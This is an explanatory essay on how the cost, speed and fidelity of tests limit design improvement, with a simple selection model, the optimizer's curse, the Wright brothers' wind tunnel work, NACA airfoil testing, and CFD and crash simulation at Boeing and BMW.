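# Cheap testing and the speed of design improvement

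## How the cost and accuracy of tests limit design improvement

People improve many designs by proposing new versions, testing them and keeping the ones that do best. Engineers improve aircraft and engines this way, as breeders do crops and livestock and drug companies do medicines. The speed of improvement depends on how good the proposals are, what each test costs, how long it takes and how well its result predicts performance in actual use. Cheaper and faster tests let designers try more versions. But these tests are usually cheap because they leave out some real-world conditions, and a test that leaves out the wrong ones will make the wrong version look best. The same problem comes up in artificial intelligence (AI), where testing a new training method can take a lot of computing power.

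Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, ran thousands of metal-cutting experiments over several decades, beginning in the late nineteenth century. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon brought experimentation into the study of management by describing both management and engineering as systematic search among alternatives. Bohn and Lapré (2011) give this history in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, a survey of how companies learn from experiments, and estimate that in some situations a better testing strategy can speed up learning tenfold.

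### The design loop

Designers usually run experiments in series. Bohn and Lapré divide each experiment into planning, setting up, running and analysing, and Thomke (2014), in *Accelerating Learning by Experimentation*, describes nearly the same cycle of designing, building, running and analysing. The steps repeat because the analysis of one experiment suggests what to try next. The purpose of the experiments can change along the way. Engineers who face a new fault in a long manufacturing process may first find out where it arises, then test possible causes, then test a repair and look for side effects, and finally tune the repair for the best result.

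A baker who wants a loaf that sells better goes through the same loop. Each recipe the baker could try is a *candidate*, or one version of the design. The baker can test a recipe properly by selling the bread for a week and counting the loaves sold. The *cost per test* is the flour, the labour and the sales lost if the recipe is bad. The *cycle time*, from proposing a candidate to having a result that can guide the next one, is a little over a week.

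Alternatively, the baker can make a single roll and taste it the same afternoon. Tasting is a *surrogate test*, a cheaper or faster test that stands in for the real one. Its *fidelity* is how well its scores track true performance, measured here by the correlation between taste scores and weekly sales across many recipes. At a correlation of 1, the baker could rank the recipes perfectly by taste, and at 0, ranking by taste would be no better than ranking at random. The baker could also taste fifty rolls and sell only the three best kinds for a week each. This is a *multi-fidelity search*, which uses cheap tests to screen many candidates and expensive tests on the few that remain.

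Two faults can lower the correlation between test results and real performance. One is random error, as when the oven ran hot that day or the baker had a cold. The other is a mismatch between the test and actual use, as when customers want bread that keeps until Thursday but the baker tastes it fresh. Bohn and Lapré treat these separately, as signal-to-noise ratio and fidelity. The distinction matters because repeating a test reduces only random error. Around 2010, Google tested changes to its search page on roughly 1% of the relevant queries. This could give a sample of a million in a day, which almost eliminated random error and was enough to detect an improvement of one part in 10,000. But such experiments record what people do within one session, and a company often cares about what they do over years. A change can have opposite effects on the two, and a larger sample of sessions won't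 reveal this.

Testing takes up busy engineers' time and equipment that could be making products, and these often matter more than the money spent. Semiconductor factories ration experiments by quota. A development project might get five ordinary batches of wafers a week and two "hot" ones, which go to the front of the queue at every step. A hot batch takes about half as long as an ordinary one, but it delays every ordinary batch behind it.

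Surrogates range from pilot production lines, close to the real thing, through laboratory tests to computer simulations and simple equations. Tests further along that range are generally cheaper, faster and less noisy, but they lose fidelity. How much they lose depends on the problem. One steel company found that water flows much like molten steel, so it could test new equipment with scale models and water. At Bekaert, a large producer of steel wire, factories sometimes applied results from small laboratories at the company's research centre, and on average these results slowed the factories' learning. The laboratories had left out complications of full-scale production, such as how the machines were configured. Bekaert went on to do most of its experiments on a special production line inside its home factory.

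In a semiconductor example from Bohn and Lapré, engineers suspect a fault in layer 10 of a 30-layer chip, and each layer takes two days. They take a routine batch that has just finished layer 9, treat 14 wafers by a new method and 10 by the old one, and wait 42 days for finished chips. If they can instead measure an electrical property directly after layer 10, they get an answer within days, and it is less noisy because the wafers have not yet picked up random differences from 20 more layers. But this measurement is a trustworthy surrogate only if the engineers know that the property predicts the speed of the finished chip and that no later step interacts with the change. They still look closely at the first finished chips, and if those disagree with the early measurement, they revise their account of how the two are related.

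### How much a round of testing gains

A simple model makes the effects of test cost and fidelity comparable. Suppose a designer has a budget B for one round of testing and each test costs c, so the designer can test N = B/c candidates. Assume that the candidates' true values and test scores are both normally distributed, and that the true values have standard deviation σ. Fidelity is ρ, the correlation between scores and true values. The designer picks the candidate with the highest score, and the gain from the round is how much better that candidate is, on average, than a typical one.

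The calculation has two steps. The highest of N scores lies, on average, m(N) standard deviations above the mean score, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. And a candidate whose score lies one standard deviation above the mean has a true value that lies, on average, only ρσ above the mean, because part of the high score is luck or mismatch. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain:

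G = ρ · σ · m(N)

If weekly sales differ between recipes with a standard deviation of 20 loaves, and tasting has a fidelity of 0.5, a baker who tastes 100 recipes and picks the best can expect to sell about 25 more loaves a week than with an average recipe. That average recipe may be worse than the bread already on sale. Bohn and Lapré point out that most new ideas in mature production processes make things worse.

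No simple formula gives m(N) exactly, but the online essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it up to N = 200 and compares ways to compute it for larger N. m(N) is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. It never exceeds √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. The gains, in units of σ, are then as follows.

| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
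|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 3.85 |

A designer who tests 100 candidates at a fidelity of 0.8 gains about 2.01σ. One who tests 10,000 candidates at a fidelity of 0.5 gains slightly less, about 1.93σ, despite running 100 times as many tests. The second designer would need to test about 20,000 candidates to match the first. With perfect fidelity, a designer would gain 1.93σ by testing only 23 candidates.

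This case for accuracy depends on the designer being able to afford 100 accurate tests. If the budget covers only two, picking the better of two candidates at a fidelity of 0.8 gains 0.45σ. If a rough test with a fidelity of 0.5 costs half as much, the same budget covers four, and picking the best of four candidates gains 0.51σ. By contrast, a designer who can afford 100 accurate tests should switch only if the rough test costs less than about one two-hundredth as much. With a budget for a single accurate test, the designer has no other candidate to compare and gains nothing. So cheap surrogates are worth most where real tests are so expensive that designers can run only a handful.

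Dividing the gain by the cycle time T gives a rate of improvement:

R = ρ · σ · m(N) / T

Cattle breeders use a formula of this kind to predict genetic gain per year. Halving the cycle time doubles the rate of gain, as long as the designer can pay for twice as many rounds and each round starts with fresh variety. Doubling the fidelity also doubles the rate. Halving the cost per test has a much smaller effect. If it lets the designer test 200 candidates instead of 100, m(N) rises from 2.51 to 2.75, so the gain per round rises by less than a tenth.

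In apple breeding, T is very long. A seedling takes about five years to bear fruit, and breeders may wait 15 years to learn whether it will be a dwarf or a full-sized tree. Bohn and Lapré describe how botanists insert "fast flowering" genes from a poplar to get the first fruit in about one year. American apples also have little genetic variety, which keeps σ small, because nearly all of them descend from a small stock of seeds. One government scientist collected 949 wild variants in Central Asia, roughly doubling the stock of apple genes available to breeders. Under the formula, both measures speed up improvement, though neither makes a single test more accurate.

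### Why the winning score is too high

When several candidates are tested, random error usually inflates the highest score. Suppose three candidates have exactly equal value, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The test is unbiased for each candidate taken alone, but the highest of the three scores will be 0.85 units above the true value on average. Anyone who picks the winner and believes its score will therefore usually be disappointed.

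The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. The expected disappointment is smaller when the candidates' true values lie further apart, because a high score then more often belongs to a good candidate. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced faulty simulation results but kept this conclusion.

If each score in the normal model is the true value plus an independent random error, the scores have a standard deviation of σ/ρ, which is larger than the true values' σ. On average, the winner's score is σm(N)/ρ above the mean, but its true value is only ρσm(N) above it. The real lead is therefore ρ² times the apparent lead, or 64% at a fidelity of 0.8 and 25% at 0.5.

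Of the two designers above, the one who runs 100 tests at a fidelity of 0.8 finds a winner that appears to be 3.13σ better than average but is really 2.01σ better. The one who runs 10,000 tests at a fidelity of 0.5 finds a winner that appears to be 7.70σ better but is really 1.93σ better. A manager who compared the projects by their winning scores would prefer the one with the rough test, because its score is more than twice as high, even though its design is slightly worse.

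A designer who knows ρ can correct for this by multiplying the winner's lead by ρ². One who doesn't can test the winner again, because the error in the new measurement did not affect the selection. Retesting removes only the random part of the overestimate. If the winner scored well on the surrogate for a quality that doesn't help in real use, the second score will be too high for the same reason as the first. This can happen when a baker judges rolls fresh but customers buy them for the week.

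### What the formula leaves out

The normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that very few candidates lie far above the rest, so searching longer soon adds little. In some fields, a few candidates are worth vastly more than all the others. If the values have a power-law tail, the expected value of the best of N candidates grows roughly as N raised to some power. With a power of one half, increasing the number of tests from 100 to 10,000 makes the best find about ten times as valuable, compared with a gain of 54% in the normal model. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, found that the number of product ideas a company should test in parallel depends on the shape of the tail as well as the price of a test. The effect of falling prices on profits and total spending also depends on the tail's shape. If the test's errors have fat tails, it occasionally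 gives a worthless candidate an enormous score, and a longer search mostly turns up more of these candidates.

Most real designs also improve over many rounds, each starting from the last winner. With 1,000 tests in a single round, the gain is 3.24ρσ. Splitting them into ten successive rounds of 100 would give about 25ρσ, provided that the candidates in each round varied as widely around the latest winner as the first ones did around the starting point. If the price of a test halves, a designer who works in small rounds and has time for more of them gets roughly twice the progress. The steeply diminishing returns in the table therefore apply to a single round of selection.

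The proviso is hard to meet, because good designs tend to become harder to improve. Later rounds also produce designs for which nobody has checked the surrogate against the real thing, so the fidelity measured on early candidates may no longer hold. The standard for judging designs can also change. Gabora (2013) raised this objection to theories that explain creativity as variation followed by selection. When a painter makes a series of sketches, each sketch affects how the painter judges the next, so the sketches do not form one batch from which to choose the best. Similarly, an engineer's standard changes when a prototype shows that the customer wanted something else.

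The formula's last omission is that a test can show designers more than how their designs rank. From a week of poor sales, the baker learns only that a recipe failed. By cutting a loaf open, the baker may see that the dough never rose, and will then propose better recipes. The formula takes the quality of proposals as given, so it misses this benefit, which can make a less accurate test the better choice. INFORMS (1998), in *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor*, an account of Thomke's research, notes that computer simulations are often less accurate than physical tests but give experimenters much more data per run, so that even a failed design can guide the next one. Timing can also favour less accurate tests, because a flaw costs more to fix the later designers find it. *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (2001) derives the best schedule of tests by balancing this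 rising cost of redesign against the price of tests at different levels of fidelity. An early, inaccurate test that catches one serious flaw may pay for itself even if it ranks the remaining candidates badly.

### Testing in a model before testing in the world

Natural selection is the extreme case of a slow test. Each candidate is an organism with a new combination of genes, the test is its whole life, and each cycle takes a generation. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged creatures in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" by how they get round this limit. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, have a design that is fixed at birth, and they live or die by it. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can try different actions within one life and repeat those that work, unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures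 first try actions in an inner model and discard the worst. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who had written that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The inner model is a surrogate test, and Dennett recognised that it must contain a lot of information about the outside world, or the actions chosen with it will be no better than guesses.

In a 1960 paper, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and the retention of what works. He restated much of the paper in his last article, published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). In his account, sight, memory and thought are "vicarious" processes, which let an organism reject a bad trial without dying from it. These shortcuts came from earlier blind trials, and they also work by generating and discarding possibilities, but inside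 the head. Applied to design, this means that somebody must first run the trials that make a surrogate test accurate. A baker can judge a recipe from one roll after years of seeing which loaves sold.

Testing in a model is one proposed reason why deliberate design is faster than evolution, since a trial that evolution runs over an organism's life can be run in an afternoon or a moment's thought. It may not be the only reason. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) adds to Dennett's tower creatures that learn by noticing that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This ability is more widespread among animals than learning by trial and error, and even a worm with 302 neurons has it. Knowledge for an inner model can therefore come from watching as well as from testing. The creatures on the top floor of Dennett's tower use words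 and tools to take over what others have found out, so they can skip many tests that somebody else has already run.

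## Wind tunnels: the Wright brothers and systematic testing of wings and propellers

Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, designed their first gliders from other people's measurements. Their main source was a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. For each angle to the wind, the table gave a curved wing's lift as a fraction of the wind's push on a flat plate of equal area facing it squarely. This fraction is a lift coefficient, c. To get the lift L in pounds, the brothers multiplied c by the wing area A in square feet, the square of the wind speed V in miles per hour, and a constant k known as Smeaton's coefficient:

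L = k · V² · A · c

The usual value of k was 0.005. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright gave the figures for that year's glider, which had 308 square feet of wing. For an angle of 3°, c was 0.545 in Lilienthal's table. In a wind of 17 miles an hour, the formula predicts about 243 pounds of lift, just enough for the machine and its pilot, who together weighed 240. At Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, that wind would not hold up even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds. The glider had scarcely a third of the lift the brothers had calculated.

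The Wrights could not tell from their flights which number was wrong. Wilbur suspected the wind gauge, Smeaton's coefficient, Lilienthal's table and the loss of lift from placing one wing above another, but every glide combined the effects of all four. Most glides were also useless for calculation because the glider sped up or slowed down on the way. Wilbur recalled in a letter that only one, on the morning of 8 August, had been of much value. *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003), a documentary history of American aerodynamics, reprints this letter and several others about the brothers' experiments.

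Back in Dayton, the brothers mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode it through calm air. Wilbur wrote to his friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, on 6 October 1901 that the wing balanced the plate at 18°, not the 5° implied by Lilienthal's table. Wilbur had also looked up the experiments of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and concluded that k should be about 0.0033. That correction alone cuts the predicted lift from 243 pounds to 160, so roughly half of the shortfall came from a constant that the brothers could correct from published work, without a tunnel.

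Wilbur was now "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was also badly wrong. Ten days later, after the first readings from a better instrument, he wrote to Chanute again and conceded that Lilienthal was much nearer the truth than the brothers had thought.

### How the balances compared lift and drag

The brothers' main wind tunnel was an open-ended wooden box 6 feet long and 16 inches square inside. According to the National Park Service's *Wind Tunnel Tests, 1901*, a fan drove air through it at about 25 miles an hour. The model wings were steel strips, mostly 6 square inches in area.

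On the lift balance, a model stood on edge, so that its lift pushed it sideways and its weight did not affect the reading. An upper crossbeam held the model, and a lower one held flat plates that faced the wind. Pivoting arms joined both beams to the same upright axles. NASA's *Lift Balance* explains how a measurement went:

1. The operator set the model at an angle to the wind and started the fan. The model's lift turned the axles one way and the wind's push on the plates turned them back, until the balance came to rest.
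2. The model's drag was also turning the axles. To remove this effect, the operator loosened a friction joint and moved the upper arms until they lay parallel to the wind. In that position the drag pulled straight along the arms and could not turn them. This usually took several adjustments.
3. The operator read from a dial the angle a through which the lower arms had swung.

If the arms have length d and the push on the plates is D, the lift turns the axles with a torque of L · d, and the plates turn them back with a torque of D · d · sin a. At rest these are equal, so sin a = L/D. Both L and D are proportional to k and V², which therefore cancel, leaving

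c = sin a × (area of plates ÷ area of model)

The plates had a total area of 8 square inches, so a 6-square-inch model that gave an angle of 30° had a lift coefficient of 0.67. Unsteady wind from the fan had little effect on the result, because it changed the force on the model and on the plates in the same proportion. The brothers also did not need a wind gauge or a value for Smeaton's coefficient, k.

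A separate balance measured the ratio of drag to lift. Its arms swung until the two forces on the model balanced, at an angle whose tangent is drag divided by lift. NASA's *Drag Balance* notes that a glider descends at this same angle. At 6°, for example, drag is about a tenth of lift.

Most of the difficulty was in straightening the wind, and the brothers spent nearly a month on it before the wind's direction varied by less than an eighth of a degree. During measurements they let nobody move a large object in the room, and the observer always stood in the same place. Wilbur put the possible error at 5% for the lift of any one model, but only about 2% for comparisons between models, which are all a designer needs to rank candidates. The comparisons were more accurate because an error in the reference plates raised or lowered all the results together.

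### What the tests cost and what they changed

Sources differ on how many wing shapes the Wright brothers tested, partly because the brothers made many rough trials first. NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models* gives a figure of 100 to 200 models, of which the brothers chose about 30 for detailed tests. The National Park Service counts more than 200 surfaces tested in about two months. The main tests began around 22 November 1901 and ended by 7 December. In his letters, Wilbur mentions measuring the lift of about 30 surfaces at 14 angles each, or about 420 readings.

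The materials cost very little. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *1901 wind tunnel* describes a pine box with balances made of spoke wire and discarded hacksaw blades. Time away from the bicycle business was a greater burden. Wilbur estimated that flying had taken at least two thirds of his time over six months, and the brothers stopped on a date they had set in advance, with many questions still open.

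Before building the final balance, Wilbur expected that a complete lift table for angles up to 30° would take half an hour. The 1901 gliding season took up much of July and August and needed a 22-foot glider, a shed and a camp on the coast. The Library of Congress' *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers* puts the number of flights that season at 50 to 100. All of them used one pair of wings, whose curve the brothers flattened partway through. The brothers also spent a month on the tunnel's airflow, so the average time per test was low only because they then ran so many tests.

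The Wrights arranged the models in series. Models 7, 8 and 9, for instance, had the same area and outline and differed only in the depth of their curve, which was a twelfth, a sixteenth or a twentieth of the wing's width from front to back. This helped them check for errors. When the lift of model 7 dipped at 10° and rose sharply at 12½°, Wilbur suspected the instrument. Models 8 and 9 then showed matching dips and humps, so the cause had to be the wings.

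The brothers also found general rules from the series. A wing that was long from tip to tip and narrow from front to back reached high lift at a smaller angle. A deeper curve added less lift than Lilienthal's work suggested, but changed drag markedly. The brothers also copied the shape of Lilienthal's test wing and found his figures accurate within the limits of his apparatus. They had mistakenly applied his table to a wing of a different shape.

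Each wing of the 1901 glider was only about three times as long as it was wide. The 1902 glider had nearly the same wing area, but its wings were 32 feet long and 5 feet wide, with a much flatter curve. Wilbur told Chanute that its lift figures were a rough average of those for wing models 9, 12 and 35, and that the brothers had never tested a surface exactly like it. The Wrights had used the tests to learn how performance varied with shape, rather than to pick the best tested candidate as in the earlier model. The new glider overcame the lift problems of the earlier ones.

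### Propellers and parameter variation

A propeller blade is a twisted wing that travels in a spiral, and the Wrights used their tunnel results to design the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane. Over the next decade, no theory predicted propeller performance well enough for designers to rely on it. From 1916, William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford University, measured performance instead. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how they varied the features that define a blade's shape, along with the air speed and rotation speed.

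Durand and Lesley's first series had 48 model propellers. They used three values of pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through air as a screw cuts through wood. They used two variants of each other feature, which were the way pitch changed along the blade and the blade's width, outline and cross-section. The series included every combination (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48), so for any feature they could compare propellers that differed in that feature alone.

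Propeller researchers did not need a separate test for every size and speed. If V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter, propellers of the same shape behave nearly alike whenever V/(nD) is the same. A 3-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 60 feet per second has a ratio of 0.67. A 9-foot propeller turning 20 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 120 feet per second has the same ratio. Designers of many different aircraft could therefore use one curve for each propeller shape.

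Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, made these tests a case study in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He calls the method parameter variation, which means measuring performance repeatedly while systematically changing the variables that define a device or its operating conditions. It works without a complete theory because a designer can use measurements of how much efficiency changes with pitch without knowing why it changes. If performance changes smoothly, a curve through the measured points also predicts the performance of propellers between them. This greatly reduces the testing needed, since trying every combination of ten values for each of the five features would have taken 100,000 propellers.

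Engineers still need some theory to choose the variables and to scale up the results. The curves also hold only within the range tested, and testing two values of a feature can show which is better but not whether a third would be better still. Vincenti regarded what engineers learn this way as a kind of knowledge in its own right. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* cites his example of the Britannia Bridge, an iron railway bridge in Wales, whose builders gained knowledge that was later useful in designing all-metal aircraft.

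Measurements could also improve theory. In 1922 Max Munk, a German engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American agency that later became NASA, published a theory of thin wings. According to Hansen and colleagues, he started from a wing known to work and fitted the analysis to it because he doubted that mathematics alone would produce better wings.

### Small models and the Reynolds number

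Tests on models are useful only if a small wing behaves like a large one of the same shape. This depends largely on the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the moving air with its viscosity, or stickiness:

Re = ρVL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, μ its viscosity and L the width of the wing from front to back. A Wright model one inch wide, in a wind of 25 miles an hour, had a Reynolds number of about 19,000. The 5-foot-wide wing of the 1902 glider, at a typical gliding speed of 24 miles an hour, had a Reynolds number of about 1.1 million, almost 60 times as high.

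At a low Reynolds number, air breaks away from the wing more easily, so a small model tends to have more drag for its size than the full-size wing and to lose its lift at a smaller angle. These effects are greater for thick wings than for thin ones, so small-scale tests can rank wings in the wrong order. Early designers preferred thin wings because of results from small tunnels. Repeating those tests would not have revealed the mismatch with real flight, but German tests in a larger tunnel in 1917 showed how well thick wings performed. Thick wings also have room for strong internal beams, so they need fewer external wires, which add drag.

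A faster wind can't easily make up for a small model. A one-inch wing would need a wind of about 1,400 miles an hour to match the glider, but that is well above the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. Tunnels big enough for whole aircraft were very expensive. Munk proposed putting a tunnel inside a pressurised tank instead. Compressing air makes it denser but hardly changes its viscosity, so the Reynolds number rises in proportion to the pressure. A one-tenth-scale model, for example, needs air ten times as dense, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

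In 1921 the world had more than 20 wind tunnels, all operating at normal atmospheric pressure. NACA's variable-density tunnel, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission dates to 1923, could run at about 20 times that pressure. A one-twentieth-scale model could then match the Reynolds number of a full-size wing at the same airspeed.

NACA's engineers used this tunnel to test wing cross-sections whose shapes they varied systematically. In 1933 they published results for 78 related sections, each with a four-digit name that describes its shape. The 2412 section, for example, has a curve that rises to 2% of the wing's front-to-back width and peaks 40% of the way back, and its thickness is 12% of that width. Designers could now look up the lift and drag of a suitable section instead of commissioning new tests. The DC-3 airliner used sections from this family, and the Cessna 172, a light aircraft,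 later used the 2412.

The air in the pressurised tunnel was much more turbulent than the open sky, which distorted measurements of drag and maximum lift. NACA's engineers had to correct for this, and later built tunnels with smoother airflow. Differences in scale between models and aircraft also continued to cause errors at higher speeds. In the 1960s, model tests of the C-141 military transport showed the shock wave in the wrong place on its wing. Engineers could not yet compute the airflow over such a wing accurately.

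### How much the Wrights owed to their tunnel

According to the National Park Service, the Wright brothers came to consider their wind tunnel experiments the most valuable part of their work. But a tunnel alone was not enough to produce an aeroplane. Francis Wenham, a British engineer, completed the first one in 1871, and Horatio Phillips used another in 1884 to show that curved wings lift better than flat ones. Hiram Maxim had one by 1896. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recalled that Maxim gave up on flight after spending $100,000.

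For their 1902 design, the Wrights needed to know how lift and drag would change if they made a wing longer or flatter, and they could not learn this from the existing data. Truth in Aviation History, a blog critical of the Wrights, argues that the tunnel merely led them back to wing shapes that Lilienthal and others had already used. This is partly fair, since they confirmed much of Lilienthal's data.

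The brothers' work on control owed little to the tunnel. In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur said that wings and engines were already good enough to fly, and that balancing and steering were the main problem left. He and Orville had been twisting their gliders' wings since 1900 to keep the gliders level. But Callander notes in *The Critical Twist* that the early gliders kept slipping sideways until the brothers added a movable rudder. A model clamped to a balance could not have revealed this fault, which appears only when a free-flying glider banks. Flying exposed later faults too. In 1904 the brothers made 105 starts in their powered aeroplane and, as Wilbur reported to Chanute, cured its tendency to tilt too far in tight turns.

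But the brothers could get this flying practice only with wings that produced enough lift. They calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and they had hoped to practise for hours at a time by flying a glider like a kite in a steady wind. In 1900 their wings lifted so poorly that they managed about two minutes of gliding. In 1902, with wings designed from the tunnel data, they made between 700 and 1,000 glides. They might have reached similar wings by building a new glider each summer, but at one or two shapes a season, trying ten would have taken at least five years.

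## Simulation: aircraft wings and car crashes

A wind tunnel test requires a physical model of each candidate wing, whereas a computer can simulate the airflow from a description of the wing's shape. Engineers call this computational fluid dynamics (CFD). They had known the equations of airflow since the nineteenth century, but *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) reports that in 1980 they still lacked the hardware to solve them. Boeing, where Ball was a chief engineer, later tested far fewer wings in tunnels. Carmakers began to simulate crashes in a similar way.

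### What the computer calculates

A computational fluid dynamics (CFD) program divides the space around a wing into cells, often millions of them. Air carries mass, momentum and energy from one cell to the next, so the program adjusts the pressure and speed in every cell until the flow in each is consistent with the flow in its neighbours. It then adds up the pressure and friction over the wing's surface to get lift and drag.

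The largest approximation concerns turbulence. Air near a wing contains eddies much smaller than any affordable cell, so most programs calculate only the average flow. But the equations contain products of speeds, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If the air at one point moves at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half, its average speed is 10, but the average of its squared speed is 104, not 100. In general, if u is the speed at a point and u′ is its momentary departure from the average,

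average of u² = (average of u)² + average of u′²

The last term, which is 4 in this example, depends on the eddies that the program left out. Engineers estimate it with a turbulence model, a set of formulas that researchers fit partly to experimental data. These models work best where the air follows the wing's surface and are least reliable where it breaks away.

Boeing's engineers also had a simpler, cheaper program, TRANAIR, which ignores friction except in a thin layer next to the aircraft. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009), a talk by a Boeing engineer, puts its use at tens of thousands of cases a year. Boeing ran only thousands a year on one of its fuller programs.

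In a crash simulation, a mesh covers the digital car, and software calculates how the forces in the crash affect each point of the mesh, as the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* explains. The program moves every point a tiny distance, works out the new forces and repeats. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) describes a BMW simulation of a frontal crash at 35 miles an hour. The mesh had 120,000 elements, and the program took about 58,000 steps to simulate 70 milliseconds of the crash.

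Each step therefore covered about 1.2 millionths of a second. Steps have to be this short because none can last longer than sound takes to cross the smallest element, and sound travels only about 6 millimetres through steel in one such step. If engineers halve the width of every element in a sheet-metal body to capture finer detail, there are four times as many elements and twice as many steps, so the computer does eight times as much work. Engineers must also supply formulas for how each metal stretches and tears and how each weld fails, and errors in these formulas can make a weak car look safe.

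### How many wings Boeing tested

A chart in Tinoco's talk shows how many wing designs Boeing tested in wind tunnels for successive airliners, from the 767 around 1980 to the 787: 77, 38, 18, 11 and 11. The figure of 77 is uncertain. Boeing (2003) quoted the head of the 787 programme as saying that the 767 had needed more than 50 wing configurations, and Boeing (2004) gave the past maximum as 60. The chart may combine the 767 with the 757, which Boeing developed at the same time. In all three sources, the 787 needed only about a dozen wings or fewer.

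Ball's version of the chart shows simulation runs growing to 60 times their original number. These runs were cheap compared with tunnel tests. Tunnel tests on engine housings cost $150,000 per configuration, according to 2003 Boeing slides on the website of NITRD, the American government's computing research programme.

The number of wings fell by about 86%, but tunnel testing for the aircraft's outer shape fell by only 50%, according to the heading of Tinoco's chart. This suggests that engineers tested each wing more thoroughly. Simulation also can't explain all of the fall in the number of wings, since Ball lists lessons from earlier Boeing aircraft among the foundations of the 787's design.

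Simulation changed how engineers proposed wing shapes as well as how they screened them. In the 1980s, Boeing's engineers could not meet their drag targets by what Tinoco calls "cut & try". They turned to inverse design, in which an engineer chooses the pressures the air should exert on the wing and a program calculates a shape that produces them. They used this method for the 777. When inverse design failed to meet the targets for a four-engined aircraft in the 1990s, they had programs search directly for low-drag shapes, and later designed the 787 this way.

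### How far engineers could trust the results

Aerodynamicists measure drag in counts, each equal to 0.0001 of the drag coefficient. Griffiths and Wright, in *Performance Testing with High Productivity*, equate one count to 200 pounds of payload for an airliner taking off from a high airfield on a hot day.

Boeing's programs did not predict total drag this accurately. But when Tinoco added the same fixed correction to all of a program's results, they followed the wind tunnel measurements across a range of speeds and angles. Programs disagreed about a design's total drag but gave nearly the same difference in drag between two designs. Accurate comparisons were enough for choosing a wing, as they had been with the Wright brothers' balances.

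A workshop in 2006 tested whether programs could predict such a difference. Participants calculated how much the drag of a model aircraft would change with a new fairing, a smooth cover over the joint between wing and body. Engineers considered the programs validated, but the answers were so scattered that an engineer who picked one program at random could have been badly wrong. Some of the simulations showed a large patch of air breaking away near the joint and odd pressures on the wing. After Tinoco's team excluded these, the remaining predictions agreed closely, and NASA's wind tunnel measurements confirmed them in October 2007. The team had presented the filtered results more than a year earlier, so the measurements did not influence which simulations it excluded.

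Tunnel results can also mislead. Boeing's developers once spent nearly a year trying to make a simulation match the measured position of a shock wave on a wing. No simulation could have matched it reliably, because tiny changes in speed or angle at that flight condition moved the shock a long way. Engineers also used CFD to correct tunnel measurements for the small scale of the models.

Some flight conditions still needed physical tests. Ball (2009) noted that engineers needed much wind-tunnel testing to get data on the forces an aircraft must withstand and on its stability and control. In many of these conditions, air breaks away from the wing, as when a pilot raises the spoilers (panels on top of the wing) or pulls up sharply from a dive near the speed of sound. Boeing also used a wind tunnel to check the 787's flaps and other devices for take-off and landing.

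### When to stop simulating and build a prototype

Carmakers had a stronger reason to simulate, because every physical crash test destroys a car. Before the early 1990s, they could not crash a new design until they had built structural prototypes, perhaps halfway through development. *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis* (Alexander, 2009) describes one model that needed 120 physical crashes, in vehicles costing from €450,000 early in development to €5,000 for production cars. One of Alexander's interviewees said that by 2009 engineers assumed simulated results were correct, crashed only a few real cars and were very rarely surprised. Alexander worked for a company that sold CFD software, so had an interest in the success of simulation.

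BMW now simulates far more crashes than it could run with real cars. It simulated about 90,000 for its latest 7 Series, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). A complex simulation can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. Crashing 90,000 real cars would cost €450 million, even at €5,000 a car. Engineers can also replay a simulated crash slowly and see parts that are hidden from cameras in a real one, which helps them propose a fix.

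But no simulation finds every error, so designers have to decide when to start building. *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) studied this decision among designers of electronic circuits. Simulation finds the first errors in a new design cheaply, but as fewer remain, each costs more to find. Thomke's rule, as given by INFORMS, is that designers should switch to prototypes when prototypes become the more efficient way to find errors.

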